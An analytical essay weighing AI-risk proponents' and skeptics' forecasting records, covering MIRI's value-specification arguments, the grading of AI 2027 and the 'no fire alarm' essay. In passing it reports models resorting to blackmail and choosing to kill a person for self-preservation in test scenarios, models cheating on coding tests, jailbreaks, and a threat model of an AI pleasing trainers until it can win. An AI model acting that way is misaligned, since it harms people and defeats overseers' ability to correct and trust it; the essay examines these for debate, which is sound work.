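They argued most about Yudkowsky's 2007 parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Someone in a wheelchair wants to save their mother from a burning building with an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the person asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Forbidding explosions leads to some other disaster, and Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

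In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" saying that the example isn't about an AI and that its point is the complexity of what an AI would have to want. The pump understands nothing, so the story can't show that an AI would fail to understand. But the wisher struggles to write down what they want, which is Barnett's second problem, and any current chatbot can identify blowing up the building as a bad plan.

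*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) supports both sides. Soares wrote that "it is not sufficient to construct a system intelligent enough to understand human intentions", because the system must also pursue them. People, for example, know why sex evolved but use contraception anyway. This is the position MIRI later took, published eight years before GPT-4. But much of the paper is about how to specify the right goals. Soares worried that a machine trained on examples of happy people might fill the world with animatronics that imitate happiness, because nobody had thought to label those as worthless.

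Two other remarks that Barnett quotes have aged worse. In a 2017 talk, Soares called a Mickey Mouse cartoon "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. In the cartoon, Mickey tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. In 2010, Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to someone who had written that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

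Barnett is right that MIRI treated specifying human values as a hard problem, and Yudkowsky is right that he and his colleagues always saw getting a machine to care about those values as another. But they wrongly expected machines to understand people only when it was nearly too late to correct them, so they thought programmers would have to specify human values beforehand. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted GPT-4's command of language so early, and called this "an update to some of our models of AI".

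Of the five possible responses, they mainly chose to fall back on a reason they had given earlier, though Bensinger made a partial admission. A reader who reviewed the post was franker, writing that "we" had thought in 2007 that nobody could safely extract human values into a convenient form, and that "we" had since learned otherwise. Barnett admitted a year later that his careless wording had helped people misread him.

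### Does understanding make caring easier?

The two sides still disagree about how reassuring GPT-4 is. One commenter compared consulting it to dialing a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good, and said nobody would call that a solution to alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

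A more technical objection starts from the idea that training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the training data. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its chance. Then the odds of getting the intended goal rather than a rival one are

2^(bits for the rival − bits for the intended goal).

Understanding people improves a model's odds of having the intended goal only if it shortens the description of that goal by more than it shortens the descriptions of rival goals. If the intended goal takes 1,000 bits to describe and a rival takes 990, the odds are 1 to 1,024 for the intended goal. A model that knows a lot about people might need only 30 bits for the intended goal, but if it needs 20 for the rival, such as pleasing the trainers until it is safe to stop, the odds are the same.

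*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a reason to think that understanding human concepts helps somewhat. Current models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean very early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. Natural selection, Yudkowsky's favorite comparison, couldn't point human motives directly at the spread of genes. A fair middle position seems to be that GPT-4 should have lowered MIRI's estimate of the danger, but by much less than evidence about what AI systems care about would.

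### Single-minded machines and misbehaving chatbots

In a later restatement, Barnett said he thinks it was common on LessWrong around 2015 to believe that programmers would give an AI a goal, such as "make as many paperclips as you can", and that the AI would pursue it literally, whatever the consequences. Chatbots rarely behave like that. They are general systems that mostly do what people mean, so the belief was wrong about the first general AI systems.

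In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems strange drives that only partly overlap with helpfulness. Their online appendix lists six kinds of evidence, including cases in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic invented, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.

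In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that these behaviors are rare and look human rather than alien. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss models' good behavior on the grounds that developers train them to seem friendly. By that logic, they say, a colleague who brings in cookies might be plotting to poison everyone.

Whether blackmail is a human or an alien habit matters little if the blackmailer is far cleverer than its victims. The objection about good behavior is stronger, as the Forecasting Research Institute's formula for cruxes shows. Suppose a proponent puts the risk at 90 percent, gives an 80 percent chance that tests will reveal scheming, and would then go up to 92 percent. If the tests reveal none, the estimate has to fall to

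(0.90 − 0.8 × 0.92) / 0.2 = 82 percent.

A proponent who was confident of finding misbehavior should worry only slightly more when it appears, but should have revised their view much more if it hadn't.

Yudkowsky gave his reason for discounting early good behavior years before GPT-4. In *The Value Loading Problem* (2015), he imagined an AI that learns from examples of smiling people and at first makes people smile, so that "it looks like everything is okay". Once it is clever enough, it covers the universe with microscopic smiley faces. By that reasoning, no amount of good behavior from weak systems would have reassured him much.

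The later evidence is mixed. A model that cheats to pass a coding test is doing what the test measures instead of what the programmer wanted, much like Mickey's broom. The agents behind the 2026 break-ins may have done the same, though none of them was trying to kill anyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu had written that the most plausible risks are those with precedents in existing systems. The break-ins are now such a precedent, so by their own standard they should take that kind of risk more seriously.

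### What proponents said would reassure them

Few proponents have published a condition for worrying less. The clearest in the discussion of Barnett's post came from the commenter Vojta Kovarik, who said he would change his view if developers could, without adding input or output filters, make language models impossible to jailbreak. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules.) That condition is specific enough to test, and developers hadn't met it by late 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares were citing jailbreaks as evidence for their view.

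Another commenter, defending MIRI's position, thought deep learning was very bad news for alignment because its workings are so opaque. But the commenter saw language models as slightly good news, because they might let developers put ordinary human sentences "at the center of thought", where people could read them. Reasoning models, which arrived a year later, partly fulfilled that hope, though the steps they write don't always reflect how they reach their answers.

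A third commenter, much more demanding, would accept that an AI really cared about something if it were a complete emulation of a human brain. This condition is sufficient, but it barely helps in judging the systems companies are building.

The Forecasting Research Institute's concerned participants gave numbers only because it asked for them. Bengio doesn't seem to have said beforehand what would make him more optimistic.

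### AI 2027, graded by its authors

Proponents have been much more willing to commit to dates. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its first year of predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
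| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's margin over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The programming score had started at 72 percent, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. They estimated that, overall, measurable quantities were progressing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75 percent, but seven of them were about computing power, so they averaged by category and reported the lower figure. In July 2026, with more data, they revised the overall estimate to about 75 percent.

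Some of the grading is less clear-cut. Progress in the length of coding tasks AI can do almost exactly matched the pace in the team's forecasting model, but was only two-thirds of the pace shown in a graph they had published, which contained an error. They reported both figures. They also graded progress in how much AI speeds up AI research as behind schedule, mainly because they had overestimated how much it was helping at the start. The AI Futures Project (2026) comments that this grade is "arguably" too harsh.

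They judged most of the scenario's descriptive passages to be on track, but some of those were easy to get right. One described how companies train chatbots, which was already true when they wrote it. In another, they predicted that extreme incidents such as Bing's chatbot threatening users would no longer occur in normal use. They list Grok's "MechaHitler" episode only as a "potential counterexample", because users had partly provoked it.

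A slower pace means a later date. The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, that takes

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months,

which puts the start at the end of 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the team got mid-2028.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

In AXRP's *50* (2026), Eli Lifland explains that the timeline in *AI 2027* matched Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing, and that any scenario that detailed is unlikely to come true in full. By publication, according to Taylor, the rough median for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers was 2028, though critics sometimes treat the title as the authors' best guess.

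Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moved later during 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly and admitted that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full automation.

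The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They relied on METR's report on Anthropic, which estimated that progress had become about 1.9 times as fast and guessed that AI accounted for some 80 percent of the increase. That gives a speed-up from AI of

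1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times,

which they placed five months ahead of the scenario.

Both inputs are uncertain. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), points out that METR's estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions. METR also removed from the public version the evidence that growth in computing couldn't explain the change. If the estimate were 1.1, the speed-up from AI would be only 8 percent.

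The forecasters gave dates and published and explained each change, and forecasts that respond to evidence should move in both directions, so none of this is moving the goalposts. But the event they forecast has changed from a superhuman coder to an automated coder to a superhuman researcher, which makes the forecasts harder to compare. The dates also cover only when such an AI might arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

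Other people who expected rapid progress have also made predictions that did not come true on time. Miles Brundage wrote in 2025 that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, meaning billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, would apparently arrive that year. Taylor marks this as probably false. Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months, which Taylor marks as false in the sense that matters. One forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI solved one the following September, nine months late, but a skeptic whose prediction was off by that much would get no credit for it.

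A longer-range forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions. Three are on track, two are open, two are too early to judge, and one, that openly available models would fade, is wrong. The scorecard also lists what evidence would reverse each verdict, which few people on either side have done.

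### The argument that no alarm will sound

Yudkowsky has argued that waiting for a clear warning is a mistake. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where people were answering a questionnaire. People reacted 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when two actors beside them stayed calm. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to people's fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving socially acceptable.

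Yudkowsky argued that the only warning signs from AI would be like smoke, which is "always going to be arguable". Experts often can't see a breakthrough coming, even their own. In 1901, two years before he and his brother achieved powered flight, Wilbur Wright said it was fifty years away. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. Only two answered. One said AI would not score 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas. That prediction came true, but AI reached those scores in late 2019, soon after the two years were up.

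The essay also defends skeptics who revise their tests. The impressive tasks that machines manage first are disproportionately the ones that turned out to have shortcuts, so people have usually overestimated how hard those tasks were. Deep Blue's victory therefore taught people more about chess than about progress towards AGI. This is a good reason to revise a criterion once, but it becomes less convincing each time someone uses it, especially when one system passes many different tests.

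Yudkowsky was also wrong about what conversational ability would show. He mocked researchers who would believe AGI was near only when an AI seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation", writing that such an AI would already be an AGI. Etzioni said much the same about the Turing test. ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation in 2022, but few people think it was an AGI.

Yudkowsky predicted in the essay that saying AGI was ten years away would become respectable only "very soon before the end". Hinton and Bengio were saying this in 2023. Either the end is very close, or he was too pessimistic about what scientists could say in public.

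One reader suggested that people obey fire alarms because they practiced as children, so even an arbitrary signal could work if people agreed on it and rehearsed their response. Stated conditions are an attempt to establish such a signal. The essay gives good reasons to doubt that any one test will convince everybody, but governments and companies can commit to act on a signal that isn't conclusive.

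### Two asymmetries

Proponents often say that they can't be expected to wait for proof, because the proof would be the catastrophe. This is a sound reason to act early. If p is the chance of a catastrophe, L the loss and C the cost of preventing it, prevention is worthwhile when

p × L > C.

An enormous potential loss makes even a small probability of catastrophe worth acting on, but it doesn't make the catastrophe more likely. Proponents still need evidence for their probability estimates, and they can get some from AI systems weaker than the ones they worry about.

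Yudkowsky and Soares think this evidence is of limited use because engineers can test their methods on AI too weak to resist, but the methods have to work the first time on AI that could kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu answer that there are many levels of power in between. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and developers could learn from AI systems with that much power. This is right for faults that appear in time. But a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win would pass through the same levels without revealing the fault, and a very fast takeoff would leave little time to study them.

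The record is also biased because nobody would survive to credit a correct prediction of human extinction. A list of such predictions can therefore contain only failed or unresolved ones, so its length is poor evidence about the danger.

Skeptics object that a warning without a date can't be proven wrong. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that worrying about superintelligence didn't mean he expected it soon, so he would not be wrong if it never arrived. Ng's "hundreds of years" has the opposite weakness, because nobody alive can confirm it. OpenAI warned early on that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, and proponents have called many incidents wake-up calls, but these claims seldom came with a result that would have counted against them.

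Some proponents do give dates. Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan runs until 2030. In 2025 David Krueger, an AI researcher, said that "the real AI" was about five years away and would probably lead to extinction within a few years.

Even dated forecasts may not separate the two sides before about 2029. Taylor records Barnett's prediction that *AI 2027* would look roughly correct until around then, although Barnett expects no explosion in economic growth by that time. If both sides expect the same next three years, events in those years can't show which side is right, and neither side is more at fault for that than the other.

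### Specificity, accuracy and candor

The AI Futures Project has been at least as specific about dates and measurable progress as any skeptic, including Brooks, and it graded itself more strictly than Brooks graded himself. But proponents have been vaguer than Etzioni about what would change their minds about danger. Etzioni published four canaries, which had flaws, but Yudkowsky has published no comparable account of what would reassure him.

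Proponents have a better record than skeptics of predicting what AI would be able to do. Most of the skeptics who named a feat underestimated how soon AI would manage it, while the progress that *AI 2027* predicted for its first year was too fast by a third or less. The comparison isn't quite fair, because *AI 2027* was written after reasoning models had appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no link between people's overall accuracy and how worried they were. MIRI, like many skeptics, failed to foresee that machines would master language so early. Neither camp has a track record on predicting catastrophe itself.

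Candor varies more between individuals than between skeptics and proponents. Chollet, Caplan and Lifland all said plainly what they had got wrong. Ng shortened his timeline without acknowledging the change. In a note on his parable, Yudkowsky rejects the crudest reading of it but does not concede that the specification problem now looks easier.

No one has collected enough of the proponents' conditions to rank the two camps on how they respond to unwelcome evidence. Critics have searched old essays for things skeptics said AI would never do, but few people have searched as hard for results that proponents said would calm them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both sides the same questions, but its sample was too small to settle the matter.
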